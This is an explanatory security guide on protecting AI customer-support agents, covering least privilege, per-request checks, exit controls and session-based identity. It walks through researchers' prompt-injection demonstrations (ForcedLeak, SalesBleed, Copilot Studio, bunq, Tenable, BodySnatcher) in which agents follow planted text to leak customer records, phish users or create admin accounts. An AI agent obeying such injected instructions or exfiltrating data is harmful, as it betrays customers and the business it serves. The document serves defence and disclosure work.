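# Securing AI customer-support agents: limiting access, checking each action and containing a compromise

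## What a support agent is and how it can be compromised

An AI customer-support agent is a large language model (a program that generates text) that a business has connected to its customer-service software. The agent answers questions, looks up orders and issues refunds with little or no human involvement. It does this through *tools*, which are functions, such as "look up order", that the model can call and the surrounding software runs.

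A support agent is worth attacking because it can read customers' records and spend some of the company's money. It also takes part of its direction from messages that anyone can send. The agent is *compromised* when an outsider steers it or holds its credentials. The outsider may then move data to a place they control, which is called *exfiltration*, or use the agent to get into other business systems. Securing a support agent means making a compromise less likely and limiting what an attacker gains from one.

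The examples use an invented online shop with 200,000 customers and 2,000 support conversations a day. All figures about the shop are illustrative. Its agent has four tools. Record lookup fetches a customer's details from the customer relationship management (CRM) system, the database of customers, contacts and cases. Order lookup returns what a customer bought and when it arrived. The refund tool sends money back, and the email tool sends messages.

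### One refund request

Suppose a customer writes that a £40 kettle arrived cracked and asks for a refund. The software around the model adds the message to a text that already contains the shop's instructions, a description of each tool and the conversation so far. The model processes this text and generates a continuation, in this case a request to run the record lookup tool with the customer's email address. The software runs the tool under the shop's CRM account and appends the result to the text. The model processes the updated text and requests the order lookup tool, which returns the price and delivery date. If the refund rules in its instructions cover the case, the model asks the customer to confirm, requests the refund and then requests an email confirming it.

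In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues (2026) used this same cycle of reasoning, calling a tool and observing the result. Their team, from the Korean and Singaporean AI safety institutes, built a refund agent with access to a database, a file store and email. The model in such a system does not access the database directly. It writes requests that ordinary software carries out, so the shop can add checks that do not depend on the model.

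It matters a great deal whether that software enforces a rule or the rule exists only in the model's instructions. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, built a mock retailer with 500 users, 1,000 orders and 15 tools, seven of which could change the database. They wrote some of the rules into the tools' code, so that a tool returned an error if the agent named a payment method missing from the customer's profile. Other rules existed only as text. The retail policy, which *How Can Input Reformulation Improve Tool Usage Accuracy* (2025) reproduces, required the agent to identify the customer by email address or by name and zip code, to refuse requests about anyone else, and to get an explicit yes before changing an order. Yao and colleagues noted that an agent could process a return without that yes and still pass their test, since the final state of the database would be the same.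 An outsider who steers the model can get past a rule that exists only as text, but the payment check would still hold.

### Why a customer's message can steer the model

The model receives the shop's instructions, the customer's messages and data from the CRM as one stream of tokens, the fragments of text that it processes. Developers divide this stream with role tags, which label each stretch of text as the shop's instructions, the customer's message or a tool's output. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (2026) describes these tags as the intended defence against *prompt injection*, which is text that makes a model follow an outsider's instructions. The defence can fail because the model may misidentify a role or give it the wrong authority.

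Older software had a similar problem called SQL injection, in which someone types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Developers largely solved it with parameterised queries, which make the database engine treat whatever the form contains as a value. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025), David C argues that language models have no equivalent. The model predicts the next token from all the text so far, and nothing inside it enforces a line between instructions and data. Training and labelling can make an attack harder, but he doubts that developers will ever eliminate the problem as they did for databases.

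Current models convert instructions and data into the same numerical representation. *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models* (2026) offers a proof that perfect prevention of prompt injection is mathematically impossible as long as they do so and nothing enforces a separation between the two. A model might still resist nearly every attempt, and the proof does not cover designs that build in the separation.

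Customer support adds a difficulty because the shop wants customers to direct the agent. "Please refund my kettle" is an instruction from an outsider, and a good agent acts on it. The model therefore has to follow the instructions a customer is entitled to give, rather than ignore all instructions in customers' messages. In *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*, Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues (2025) note more generally that agents often have to pick up new instructions as they work. They add that even a model that obeyed no planted instructions could fill in a tool request wrongly, because it has to use the outsider's text to decide what to request.

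OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reports that the most effective real-world attacks increasingly resemble social engineering, the persuasion that fraudsters use on human staff. A filter that searches for suspicious phrases will miss many of these attacks.

*Language Model Agents Under Attack* (Zhang, 2025) tested five models then in wide use with 100 scripted customer messages across ten kinds of customer service. Each message sought a concession that the company's policy did not allow, and two language models graded the replies. The attack success rate, the share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal, was roughly 13% to 17% for a shopping hotline and about 56% for airline support. After adjustment for the setting and the grader, the rates for individual models ranged from 6.5% to 26.5%.

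These numbers are only a rough guide. Newer models have replaced the ones Zhang tested, and the agents had no tools, so the test measured only what an agent agreed to in its first reply. Still, even modest rates add up. If one in 200 of the invented shop's daily conversations contained such an attempt, the agent would face ten a day, and at a 15% success rate it would agree to one or two improper concessions. Once the agent has a refund tool, agreement can lead to payment unless something outside the model blocks it.

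### Three kinds of compromise

Injected text requires less from the attacker than any other kind of compromise. The injection is direct when the customer types it into the conversation, and indirect when the model reads it in a record, email or web page. At the shop, the model reads a delivery note that a customer wrote last month whenever record lookup returns it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* uses "prompt injection" only for instructions from someone other than the user or the AI. A shop needs a wider meaning that includes instructions from the user, because a customer is a third party to every record except their own. An attacker who relies on injected text still has to act through the agent's tools, so any check on a tool request also applies to the attacker.

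A compromised third-party component lets an attacker into the system. Suppose the shop connects a courier company's booking service so that the agent can arrange collection of the broken kettle. Anyone who takes over that service can send false results or instructions to the model, and can directly use any access the shop gave the service. Inspecting customers' messages would not prevent this, because the harmful content does not come from a customer. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, describes several ways this can happen. Attackers publish malicious tools under familiar names, developers adopt insecure components, and some tools load new code while they run. The agencies warn that a compromised component can be very hard to detect.

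The agent proves its identity to the CRM with a secret key or token, and an attacker who steals that secret can query the CRM from elsewhere without going through the model. The model's training and written instructions then offer no protection. According to the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, theft becomes possible when organisations leave keys unchanged, share one key among several agents or store keys badly. They add that the logs record the intruder's actions under a trusted name, which delays detection.

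Other lists divide the threats more finely. Anthropic's *Zero Trust for AI agents* (2026), for example, lists memory poisoning, tool poisoning and supply-chain attacks separately. In memory poisoning, the agent stores injected text and reads it again later. Tool poisoning and supply-chain attacks both work through components the agent trusts.

Data can also leak without an attacker. Baek and colleagues ran three agents through 12 routine tasks in two separately built test environments, with no one trying to extract data. Depending on the model and the environment, 15.0% to 58.3% of runs met every criterion for correct work and safe data handling. Some of the other runs failed only on correctness, but others retrieved records the task did not need or sent information to the wrong recipient. A shop that finds customer data in the wrong place therefore cannot assume that someone broke in, though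 narrower access reduces the damage in either case.

### Four ideas from computer security

*Least privilege* is the rule that each user or program gets only the access its task needs. If the shop's record lookup tool accepts any customer number, the agent's *reach*, meaning the records and actions available to whoever controls it, includes all 200,000 customers' records. If the software ties the tool to the customer in the current conversation, each conversation exposes one record. This restriction doesn't make the model harder to fool, but an attacker who steered every conversation for a whole day would get at most 2,000 records, or 1% of the total.

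A *confused deputy* is a program with high privileges that is induced to use them for someone who lacks them. For example, a customer who cannot open a stranger's record on the shop's website can ask the support agent, whose CRM account can open it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable" deputies because developers cannot fully repair them, as they can an ordinary confused deputy. A shop should therefore judge a tool by the worst an attacker could do with direct access to it.

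*Lateral movement* is the use of one compromised system to get into others. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020), published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, identifies it as the main weakness of networks that guard only their outer edge. It compares such a network to an airport where everyone past the security checkpoint is trusted. If the shop's billing software accepts any request from inside the company's network, an attacker who controls the support agent can request invoices.

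*Continuous verification* means deciding at each request whether this identity may do this action on this data now. Software outside the model, called the *policy decision point*, makes the decision. At 10:02 it allows the £40 refund for the kettle. At 10:05 the agent requests a £400 refund on another customer's order, and the policy decision point refuses it regardless of the earlier approval.

Sources differ on how recent an access decision must be. Rose and colleagues define zero trust, the approach in which no request is trusted because of its origin, in terms of decisions for each request. But one of their principles grants access by the session and accepts a check made "sometime recently". Christodorescu and colleagues set a stricter standard, which security engineers call complete mediation. The system must check every request and must not reuse an earlier authorisation, because circumstances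 may have changed. The stricter standard suits a support agent better, since one new message mid-session can change the model's goal.

### The Five Eyes support-ticket scenario

The May 2026 guidance from Australia and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance includes a short "scenario example" about a support agent in which several of these safeguards are missing. The agencies invented the scenario to illustrate a type of risk, so it cannot show how often such attacks happen. However, Christodorescu and colleagues describe 11 attacks on real AI products, several of which broke the same principles.

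In the story, an organisation deploys an agent that sorts customer-support tickets and uses internal tools to look up account information. The organisation then adds a scheduling component from another company. It gives the component broad access at startup, though nobody has thoroughly reviewed what access the component needs.

An attacker then compromises the scheduling component; the agencies do not specify how. The agent keeps relying on cached authorisation decisions, which are earlier "allow" answers stored for reuse. These give access to sensitive account-management functions that should have required a new check at every request. The system does not recheck whether the permission it granted at start-up is still appropriate, so it does not detect that anything has changed.

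In this scenario, the organisation has also failed to separate its agents from one another properly. This lets the attacker move from the support agent to agents that handle billing and refunds, leading to unauthorised access to data and financial manipulation.

The guidance recommends protections against each of these failures. The table shows which step of the story each protection addresses and what the attacker could still do if the organisation had only that protection.

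| Step in the scenario | Protection | What it would have stopped | What the attacker could still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation connects the component | A list of approved components and versions, with regular checks | An unvetted or altered component joining the system | Take over an approved component without triggering the checks |
| The component receives broad access | A privilege review and least privilege | Use of the component's access for anything beyond scheduling | Read or change appointments, and send false results to the agent |
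| The agent relies on cached decisions | A fresh decision at each request | Account changes that rest on an old "allow" | Make requests that the current policy permits |
| The attacker reaches the billing and refund agents | Separation between agents, with controls on what passes between them | The move into billing and refunds | Use everything within the support agent's own reach |

Least privilege would have been the first protection to take effect after the takeover. A scheduling service needs free time slots and perhaps an address. If the organisation had granted only those, the attacker would have gained access to a calendar and a way to send misleading text to the agent. The remaining protections would still have been needed, because false results from a trusted component are a form of indirect prompt injection.

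The value of a fresh check depends on what it covers. Throughout the story, the requests come from the genuine support agent with genuine credentials, so a policy decision point that checked only the agent's identity and its permission to change accounts would approve them every time. To stop the attacker, it would have to check which customer's case the agent is working on and whether that case calls for this change. In the invented shop, booking a courier for a kettle gives the agent no reason to change anyone's email address.

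Separation between the agents comes last in the sequence and protects only what is beyond the first agent. At the invented shop, it would have kept the attacker away from billing and refunds. But if record lookup still accepted any customer number, the attacker could access all 200,000 records through the support agent alone.

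## Trace how customer records could leave

An outsider can steal records through a support agent only if the outsider's text reaches the model, the agent can access the records, and the data has a way out. A company can check for this combination before an attack by listing every place where outsiders' text enters, every record the agent can read and every way data can leave, then looking for a path that connects all three. This check does not cover an attacker who has stolen the agent's access token and bypasses the model.

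The software developer Simon Willison (2025) gave this combination its usual name in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*. He listed 17 reports of it in commercial products since April 2023, including ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Copilot. He also warned that vendors cannot protect a business that does its own connecting of tools from different sources, because the dangerous combination may arise only once the tools are connected. The invented shop is in this position because it connects a CRM, an email tool and a courier's booking service that might each be safe alone.

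### List the entrances, the records and the exits

The table shows the lists for the shop before it adds any restrictions. All of its contents are illustrative.

| Part of the system | Outsiders' text that enters | Records the agent can read | Ways data can go out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat window | Whatever the customer types | None | The reply, with any link or image in it |
| Record lookup | Names, addresses and delivery notes that customers wrote | Details of all 200,000 customers | None |
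| Order lookup | Gift messages | Every order | None |
| Email tool | None, unless the agent also reads the answers | None | A message to any address |
| Refund tool | None | None | A payment reference that the recipient can read |
| Courier booking | Whatever the courier's service returns | Collection times | An address and a note for the driver |

No single row includes both customers' details and a way to send them out, but the rows are easy to combine. For example, a stranger types into the chat window, record lookup accepts any customer number, and the reply returns the result to them. Another path starts with a delivery note that someone saved last month. The model reads the note during an ordinary request, and customers' details leave in an email.

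The list of entrances has to include stored text, however old, because the model reads a saved note the same way it reads a new message. It also has to cover agents that only employees use, because those agents still read what customers wrote.

Exits are harder to list because many of them don't look like ways to send data. Willison describes the possibilities as almost limitless, because a tool can pass information to an attacker by calling another company's software, loading an image or offering a link to click. The payment reference and the driver's note in the table are small exits of this kind, and a shop that listed only its email tool would miss most of the exits in the right-hand column.

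### What it costs to remove one element

Removing one element is enough to break a path. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) applies this idea by limiting an agent to at most two of three properties within a session: it processes untrustworthy inputs, it has access to sensitive systems or private data, and it can change state or communicate externally. An agent that needs all three should run only under the supervision of a person or some other reliable check.

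Meta's rule is wider than Willison's because it also covers actions that "change state". A refund to a fraudster changes the shop's accounts even though no customer's data leaves, so the refund tool counts under Meta's rule even without its payment reference. Willison's advice is stricter in another respect, since he tells people who combine tools themselves to avoid the trifecta entirely, while Meta allows it under supervision.

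The shop's agent has all three of Meta's properties in almost every conversation. If the shop removed all outsiders' text, customers could no longer describe their problem in their own words. The shop could offer menus ("damaged", "late", "wrong item") and keep free text away from the model, but that would turn the support agent into an online form. Removing only some of the text would be less disruptive. For example, record lookup can leave out the delivery note unless the question concerns a delivery, and few customers would notice.

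If the shop instead removed the agent's access to private data, the agent could explain the returns policy but could not check whether the kettle had arrived, which is the kind of question many customers ask. Here too, the shop can reduce the risk with a partial measure, by letting the agent read only the current customer's record.

Blocking the routes by which records could leave disrupts the agent's work least, but the block can never be complete because an agent that cannot reply is useless. Requiring human approval for every outgoing email would take too much staff time. If each of the shop's 2,000 daily conversations produced one email and each approval took a minute, staff would spend more than 33 hours a day approving them. They would probably stop reading carefully well before then, and Meta lists a user blindly confirming a warning as one way its rule can fail. Approval makes more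 sense for unusual messages, such as one to an address that the shop has never used for that customer.

### One web form and two Salesforce disclosures

Two attacks on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, show what can happen when a vendor blocks one way for data to leave but leaves the rest of the attack path open. Both began with Web-to-Lead, a standard feature that puts a form on a company's public website and saves each entry in the CRM as a lead (a possible customer). Anyone can fill in the form without a Salesforce account.

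The security company Noma reported the earlier flaw, which it named ForcedLeak, to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News reports a severity score of 9.4 out of 10. Noma placed instructions in the form's description field. When an employee later asked the agent to process new leads, the agent followed both the request and the planted instructions. Acting as a confused deputy with an employee's access, it collected lead data from the CRM and sent the data out as part of a request for an image.

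Salesforce had a control on outgoing data. Its Content Security Policy, a list of the sites a browser may load content from, blocked images from unknown sites. But the list still included a Salesforce-related domain whose registration had expired, and anyone could buy it for about $5. According to a later post by Willison (2025), the researchers registered the domain and showed lead data arriving in their server's logs. Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that the data at risk included customers' contact details, sales pipeline data, internal communications and historical records.

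Nothing stopped text in a lead from acting as an instruction, and nobody had removed an expired domain from the list of trusted ones. Salesforce fixed the domain problem by 8 September 2025. It took back the domain and began to enforce "Trusted URLs", an allowlist (a list of permitted destinations) for links its agents produce. Noma announced the flaw on 25 September.

In an alert that The Hacker News quotes, Salesforce called the allowlist a "defense-in-depth control" against data escaping "after a successful prompt injection". The company expected some injections to still succeed and relied on the allowlist to contain them.

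Almost a year later, on 24 September 2026, the security company Zenity published SalesBleed. *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* (Poireault, 2026) describes the same entry point: instructions in a Web-to-Lead form, which an agent later read during normal work. The agent then queried account data, including company names and deal sizes. This time the data left through DNS, the system that turns a site's name into a numerical address. A DNS lookup sends out information even if no page loads, and the technique bypassed the Trusted URLs control. Zenity had reported the problem in June, and Salesforce finished fixing the bypass on 18 August.

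The exposure went beyond the data taken in the test. Zenity's researchers said they could have asked for anything the agent's query tool could reach, which in a typical installation includes accounts and contacts. The Japanese security writer 三村 (2026) adds in *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* that an attacker could also use the agent to post phishing messages in Slack. A list of ways records could leave should therefore include internal channels, where colleagues are likely to trust a message from the company's own agent.

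Between the two disclosures, the form still carried strangers' text into records that the agent read, the model could still mistake that text for instructions, and the query tool could still reach far more than one lead. The second group of researchers therefore needed only a new way to get the data out. Willison had described this pattern three months before Noma's announcement, writing that vendors promptly fix almost all such flaws, usually by blocking the route by which data leaves.

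Salesforce's choice to close an exit is defensible because it stops a known attack quickly. Restricting the form would be worse for its customers, who want one that anyone can fill in, and no one knows how to make a model reliably ignore instructions in what it reads. But Salesforce could have restricted the query tool with moderate drawbacks, since an agent that sorts new leads seldom needs the size of existing customers' deals. If the tool had returned only the lead in question, either attack would have exposed just one record, the attacker's own form entry.

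### Agents that could email anyone

A link allowlist does not stop an agent from sending customer records by email. In *A Copilot Studio Story 2* (Sharbat, 2025), Zenity tested a copy of a customer-service agent. The consulting firm McKinsey had built the original in Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for making agents, and Microsoft had presented it on its YouTube channel as an example of what the product could do. The agent read incoming customer emails, looked up missing details and forwarded each request to the right representative.

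Zenity's copy of the agent started work whenever an email arrived, regardless of the sender, and the model filled in the recipient of the outgoing message. When the researchers emailed it planted instructions, the agent sent back the contents of an internal file that matched representatives to accounts. After another email, it sent dozens of full customer records from the connected CRM. No employee clicked or approved anything. Earlier in the test, the agent had also disclosed the names of its files and tools, which suggests that a company should count an agent's own configuration among the data it can leak.

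Sharbat estimates that one email could carry about 100 rows. At that rate, 2,000 emails could carry all 200,000 of the invented shop's customer records. The shop would send that many on an ordinary day if every conversation ended with an email, so a daily limit on the number of emails would not protect it unless the shop also limited what each email could contain.

Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025. Microsoft confirmed it in March and issued a fix on 24 April. It rated the flaw critical and paid an $8,000 reward. Microsoft did not explain how the fix worked, but Zenity inferred from its tests that the fix was mainly classifiers, programs that try to recognise and block injected instructions. The original messages stopped working, but Sharbat expected different wording to get through. As far as Zenity could tell, the fix did not restrict who could start the agent or where it could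 send mail.

Willison is similarly sceptical of filters. He says a product that claims to catch 95% of attacks would earn "a failing grade" in web security, where attackers can keep trying. If the shop faced ten attempts a day, as in the earlier illustration, a filter that caught 95% of them would miss one every two days on average.

The test used a small copy rather than McKinsey's own system. The copy's internal file had about ten rows, and Mitchell (2025) reports in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records* that its CRM was a Salesforce sandbox, a separate environment for testing. The test showed that an agent of this design could leak records, but not that McKinsey's agent ever did, and the original may have had protections that the copy lacked. Mitchell also repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public agents remained open to similar attacks, but doesn't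 explain how Zenity counted them.

*Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (Security Boulevard, 2026) describes flaws in both companies' products that another security company, Capsule Security, published in April 2026. In Microsoft's Copilot Studio, an entry in a form on SharePoint, Microsoft's document and website service, led an agent to email customer data to an outsider. In Salesforce's Agentforce, instructions in a public lead form caused an agent to return lead data by email. With ForcedLeak before this disclosure and SalesBleed after it, researchers took lead or account data out of Agentforce three times in twelve months, by image request, by email and by DNS, starting from a public form each time.

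Salesforce fixed the specific scenario and, according to Claw Times, made human confirmation the default for actions that agents take by email. Requiring confirmation is more general than blocking one phrasing because it applies whatever the attacker writes, but it has the drawbacks of any approval step.

CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026) describes how form entries could override what the agent's builders intended. Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, and Microsoft patched it on 15 January 2026. Claw Times reports that the patch did not fully prevent data from leaving, whereas Security Boulevard simply lists the flaw as patched. A company that uses Microsoft's product would do better to set its own limits on who the agent can send data to than to rely on either account.

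### When the harm arrives in the reply

The Dutch online bank bunq, which has more than 20 million customers, has an AI assistant that answers questions about their accounts. The security company Blue41 found that an outsider could use the assistant to attack customers without receiving any data from it. In *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant*, Vissers and Van hamme (2026) describe a controlled test in which the attacker sent a customer €0.02 and planted instructions in the transfer's description. When the customer later asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description and displayed a phishing message that looked like the bank's own request to log in again.

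The message appeared inside the bank's app and could mention real transactions, so it would be much more convincing than an ordinary phishing email. The assistant gave private information only to the person it belonged to, but that person would have been harmed if they had believed the message and handed over login details.

A path test that checks only whether data can reach a stranger would miss this case. The Rule of Two might miss it too, because an assistant that reads outsiders' text and private data but can reply only to its own user appears to satisfy the rule. Meta acknowledges that the rule does not cover consequences such as misinformation in a reply, which Meta considers less serious, but a false request to log in can be very serious for a bank or a shop. The inventory should therefore record who might act on each outgoing message as well as who might receive data from it.

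Bunq's existing filters failed because the text of the transfer did not look malicious by itself. It became dangerous only when the assistant combined it with the customer's question and account. Blue41 and bunq discussed showing the model fewer fields that strangers can write in, separating data from instructions more clearly, restricting outbound links and monitoring the assistant for unusual answers. Blue41 then confirmed that the measures bunq chose had resolved the problem. The shop could also show its agent fewer of these fields, since the agent does not need to read a gift message to tell a customer the price of a kettle.

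Restricting links would also have made the phishing message far less useful to the attacker, because its false request to log in could not have linked to a false login page. The attacker might still have persuaded a customer to type a password into the chat or call a phone number.

An agent can also reveal one customer's records to another in its reply. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* describes a test in which the security company Tenable built a travel-booking agent and filled it with dummy customer data. A simple injection led the agent to reveal several customers' records, including credit card details, and to reduce the price of a trip to $0. Controls on links or email addresses would not have prevented the disclosure, because the person typing received the records in the chat. Preventing it requires limiting the agent to reading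 the records of the customer it is serving.

### Demonstrations and known thefts

All the attacks above are demonstrations by security researchers. The published accounts of ForcedLeak, SalesBleed, the Copilot Studio test, Capsule's findings and the bunq case do not identify any company that lost customer records to a criminal this way.

Secondary sources sometimes don't distinguish a demonstration from actual harm. OECD's *Prompt Injection Attacks Lead to Data Leaks* (2026), an entry in its public monitor of AI incidents, classes Capsule's findings as "realized harm", but an AI system generated that explanation, and the entry names no victim. Security Boulevard writes that the flaws "could have allowed" outsiders to leak data, which fits a demonstration.

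Mitchell contrasts the Copilot Studio test with two thefts of CRM data, disclosed in August 2025, that did not involve an AI agent. At Workday, a business software company, attackers contacted employees while posing as colleagues from human resources or IT, and took information from a CRM that a news outlet later identified as Salesforce. At Google, attackers tricked administrators into installing a fake version of a Salesforce tool for moving data. A shop that secured only its agent would still be open to both kinds of theft.

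However, the lack of known thefts through agents is weak evidence that none have happened. Such a theft would use the company's own agent and CRM account, so it might look like ordinary work in the logs. Companies may also discover thefts without announcing them.

The researchers' commercial interests also matter, because their companies gain if businesses worry about agents. *Agentforce Web-to-Lead Vulnerability Exposed* (Martin, 2025) describes Noma as a start-up that sells protection for companies' data and AI models. Zenity sells a platform for securing and governing agents, and Blue41 published the bunq test as a case study of its own work. In Office 365 IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025), a Microsoft 365 specialist admitted being instinctively suspicious of such reports after seeing too many exaggerated ones, but still found Zenity's sobering.

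The vendors' responses support the central technical claims, since a vendor has little reason to confirm a critical flaw that does not exist. Microsoft reproduced the behaviour that Zenity reported and paid for the finding, and Salesforce changed its product after each disclosure. The responses are not evidence of how often criminals attempt such attacks, and the researchers' warnings about that are still opinions from interested parties.

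### Controls on outgoing data

Exit controls are useful because they do not depend on recognising an attack. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* argues that a filter on incoming text is useful but should be a secondary defence. People can phrase an injection in endless ways, but a system makes only a limited range of outgoing requests, and a company can list the ones it needs.

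The shop's email tool accepts an address from the model. If the shop removes that option, ordinary software can take the address from the current customer's account, and an injected instruction can't supply a different one. For an agent like McKinsey's, which forwards requests to representatives, restricting recipients to a list of staff addresses would remove almost no useful functionality. The shop would lose a little more, since a customer could no longer ask for a receipt to go to a partner's address.

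Limiting the agent to emailing the address on a customer's account protects against a stranger who wants records sent elsewhere. It doesn't stop an attacker who can change that address, or one who is also a customer and has other people's records sent to their own address on file. Payment references and notes to delivery drivers can also carry records out, so they need controls too. The software can generate the payment reference from the order number and build the driver's note from a short list of phrases.

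**Chat windows should not load links or images automatically.** To display an image, the chat window requests the file from an address the model wrote, and that address can contain customer data. The customer may notice nothing unusual. According to Zenity, the researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated this against a Bing agent in June 2023. ForcedLeak relied on the same weakness two years later.

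The safest chat window displays only plain text. If the shop wants product pictures, the model can output a product number and the shop's software can fetch the matching picture from its own catalogue. Meta recommends the same principle in its example of a travel assistant, which may use web addresses that trusted sources return but may not construct its own. The rule has to cover links as well as images that load automatically, because one click sends whatever the address contains. It also has to apply wherever the agent's text appears, including the staff's CRM screens and emails to customers.

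**Maintained allowlists.** Where outside links are necessary, the shop can permit a short list of domains. ForcedLeak showed that a domain that was safe when added can expire and pass to a stranger while still on the list. Each entry therefore needs a named owner, a reason and a renewal date, and the shop should delete entries that nobody can justify. Someone should also check what each permitted site does. As trackr.live points out, a server on the allowlist may fetch an address on the browser's behalf, in which case the data leaves through a permitted domain.

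**Network limits.** Trusted URLs filtered the agent's output, and SalesBleed got past it. A network limit applies to the connection itself, however the model writes the link. The machine running the shop's agent needs to contact the CRM, the email service, the payment provider and the courier, and a firewall can block all other connections. To address a route like SalesBleed's, the limit would have to cover name lookups as well as ordinary connections.

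A firewall around the agent's server cannot control a customer's browser, which may load an image over a home network, so the shop still needs to restrict what its chat window displays. A business that rents its agent from Salesforce or Microsoft also usually has to rely on the vendor's network. The way the attacks worked gives good reason to limit outbound traffic, but published evidence for doing so is thin. trackr.live argues for watching outgoing requests but does not test how many attacks a network limit would stop. AIAIAI.FYI's *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2026) reports that a documented block on outbound traffic failed in the latest example of the pattern, which has since been patched. A company should try to send harmless test data out through each supposedly closed exit rather than trust the documentation.

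With all four controls in place, the shop's agent could still answer the person in the chat window. In the kettle conversation, its reply would contain the order, the price and the delivery date. The shop wants the customer who bought the kettle to get these details, but if someone else is typing, the reply leaks that customer's records.

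## Confirm which customer is asking

An agent can follow every rule it has and still leak a customer's records if it misidentifies the person asking. Suppose the invented shop tells its agent to discuss an order only with the customer who placed it. A stranger types that customer's email address into the chat, and the agent finds the matching account and replies that the kettle will arrive on Tuesday at the address on file. The stranger didn't need to inject any instructions, because the shop accepted a typed email address as proof of identity.

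Yao and colleagues' mock retailer accepted an email address, or a name and zip code, as proof of identity. That is enough for a benchmark of tool use, but in a real shop, a former partner or anyone who had read a parcel label would know these details.

### Claimed identity and proved identity

An email address, account number or order number identifies an account but does not show that it belongs to the person asking. To show that, the customer has to *authenticate* by demonstrating control of something the shop has already linked to the account. NIST's *Digital Identity Guidelines* (2025) divide the evidence into something the person knows (a password), something they have (a device that holds a cryptographic key) and something they are (a fingerprint). Multi-factor authentication combines at least two of these, so a password plus a PIN does not qualify, because both are things the person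 knows.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes these guidelines for federal agencies, and a private shop does not have to follow them. They are still useful because they rule out particular methods and explain why. The shop also has an easier task than many agencies, because it only needs to confirm that the person in the chat controls the account, without establishing their legal name.

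### Take the customer number from the session

The safest design keeps the whole question of identity away from the model:

1. The customer signs in on the shop's ordinary sign-in page. The password and any code go to the sign-in software and never enter the text that the model reads.
2. The software opens a session, which is a record on the shop's server that this browser has signed in as, say, customer 48213. It gives the browser a long random secret, and the browser sends the secret back with each message.
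3. When a message arrives, the chat software uses the secret to find the session and the verified customer number. It passes only the message to the model.
4. When the model requests a tool, the software adds the customer number from the session. The tool has no field in which the model could supply one.
5. When the session ends, the tools stop returning account data.

NIST requires the service to generate the session secret in direct response to a sign-in and to make it at least 64 bits long. The secret must also be unavailable to intermediaries between the service and the customer's device. The rule was written for browsers and apps, before most support agents existed, but a model that could read the secret would be one of those intermediaries.

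The table shows one order lookup under both designs. A user signed in as customer 48213 claims in the chat to be customer 71550 and asks about order 1043, which belongs to customer 71550. The numbers are illustrative.

| Stage | Customer number from the model's text | Customer number from the session |
|---|---|---|
| The model requests | Order 1043 for customer 71550 | Order 1043 |
| The software adds | Nothing | Customer 48213 |
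| The database searches for | Order 1043, if it belongs to 71550 | Order 1043, if it belongs to 48213 |
| The tool returns | The order, with a name and delivery address | "No such order on this account" |

In the left-hand design, the shop relies on the model to detect the false claim, but the model has no way to check it. In the right-hand design, no order number will return another customer's order, even if the model accepts the claim or an injected instruction changes the number. Tenable's test travel agent lacked this limit.

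The tool should return the same answer for an order that does not exist as for one that belongs to somebody else. Otherwise a customer could find out which order numbers are real.

The design has two gaps. It protects only the tools that use it, so a general search tool that accepts any query would let the model bypass it. The conversation can also carry data from one customer to the next. If two people share a tablet and the second signs in while the first one's chat is open, the model can still read everything it looked up for the first. The software should start an empty conversation whenever the customer number changes.

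### BodySnatcher and the email address that served as proof

Large companies use the ServiceNow platform to run IT support and other services. In October 2025 the security company AppOmni found that parts of the platform accepted a user's claimed identity without proof, and named the flaw BodySnatcher.

ServiceNow's chatbot can take messages from outside programs such as Slack, so it has to work out which ServiceNow user is writing. With its AI agent software, ServiceNow shipped new connections that relied on the user's email address and a secret that the outside program presented. The secret was the same for every company that had these connections, and it did not change. Anyone who knew it could give a user's email address and carry on a conversation as that user, without a password or second factor.

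Even a well-kept secret would have shown only which program was connecting. Nothing but the email address indicated who was using it.

According to ServiceNow's description in MITRE's *CVE-2025-12420* (2026), an entry in a public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, the flaw could let someone who had not signed in impersonate another user and do whatever that user was allowed to do. ServiceNow rated its severity 9.3 out of 10.

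AppOmni considered the impersonation a fairly small risk by itself, but it became serious because the impostor could also run AI agents. One agent that ServiceNow supplied to all its customers could create records in any table of the database, and AppOmni, posing as an administrator, used it to create a new administrator account. The agent asked for confirmation before making the changes, but the software treated the impostor's answer as the administrator's. Asking a customer to confirm a refund has the same limitation, because an impostor will confirm it too.

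AppOmni reported the flaw on 23 October 2025. A week later ServiceNow changed the secret and removed the powerful agent. It updated most of the systems it hosts and sent updates to companies that run their own copies. ServiceNow had no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw before the fix, according to CyberScoop's *ServiceNow patches critical AI platform flaw that could allow user impersonation*.

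Those measures closed the known route, but companies can build their own connections that also accept an email address as proof of identity. AppOmni therefore recommends requiring multi-factor authentication when the software links an outside person to a ServiceNow account, which would have stopped its own test at the impersonation stage. It warns that changing the setting is not enough, because the script that links the accounts must also carry out the check. AppOmni calls BodySnatcher the most severe AI-driven vulnerability found so far, but that ranking is the opinion of a vendor that sells protection for ServiceNow's agents. Its account of the flaw agrees with ServiceNow's.

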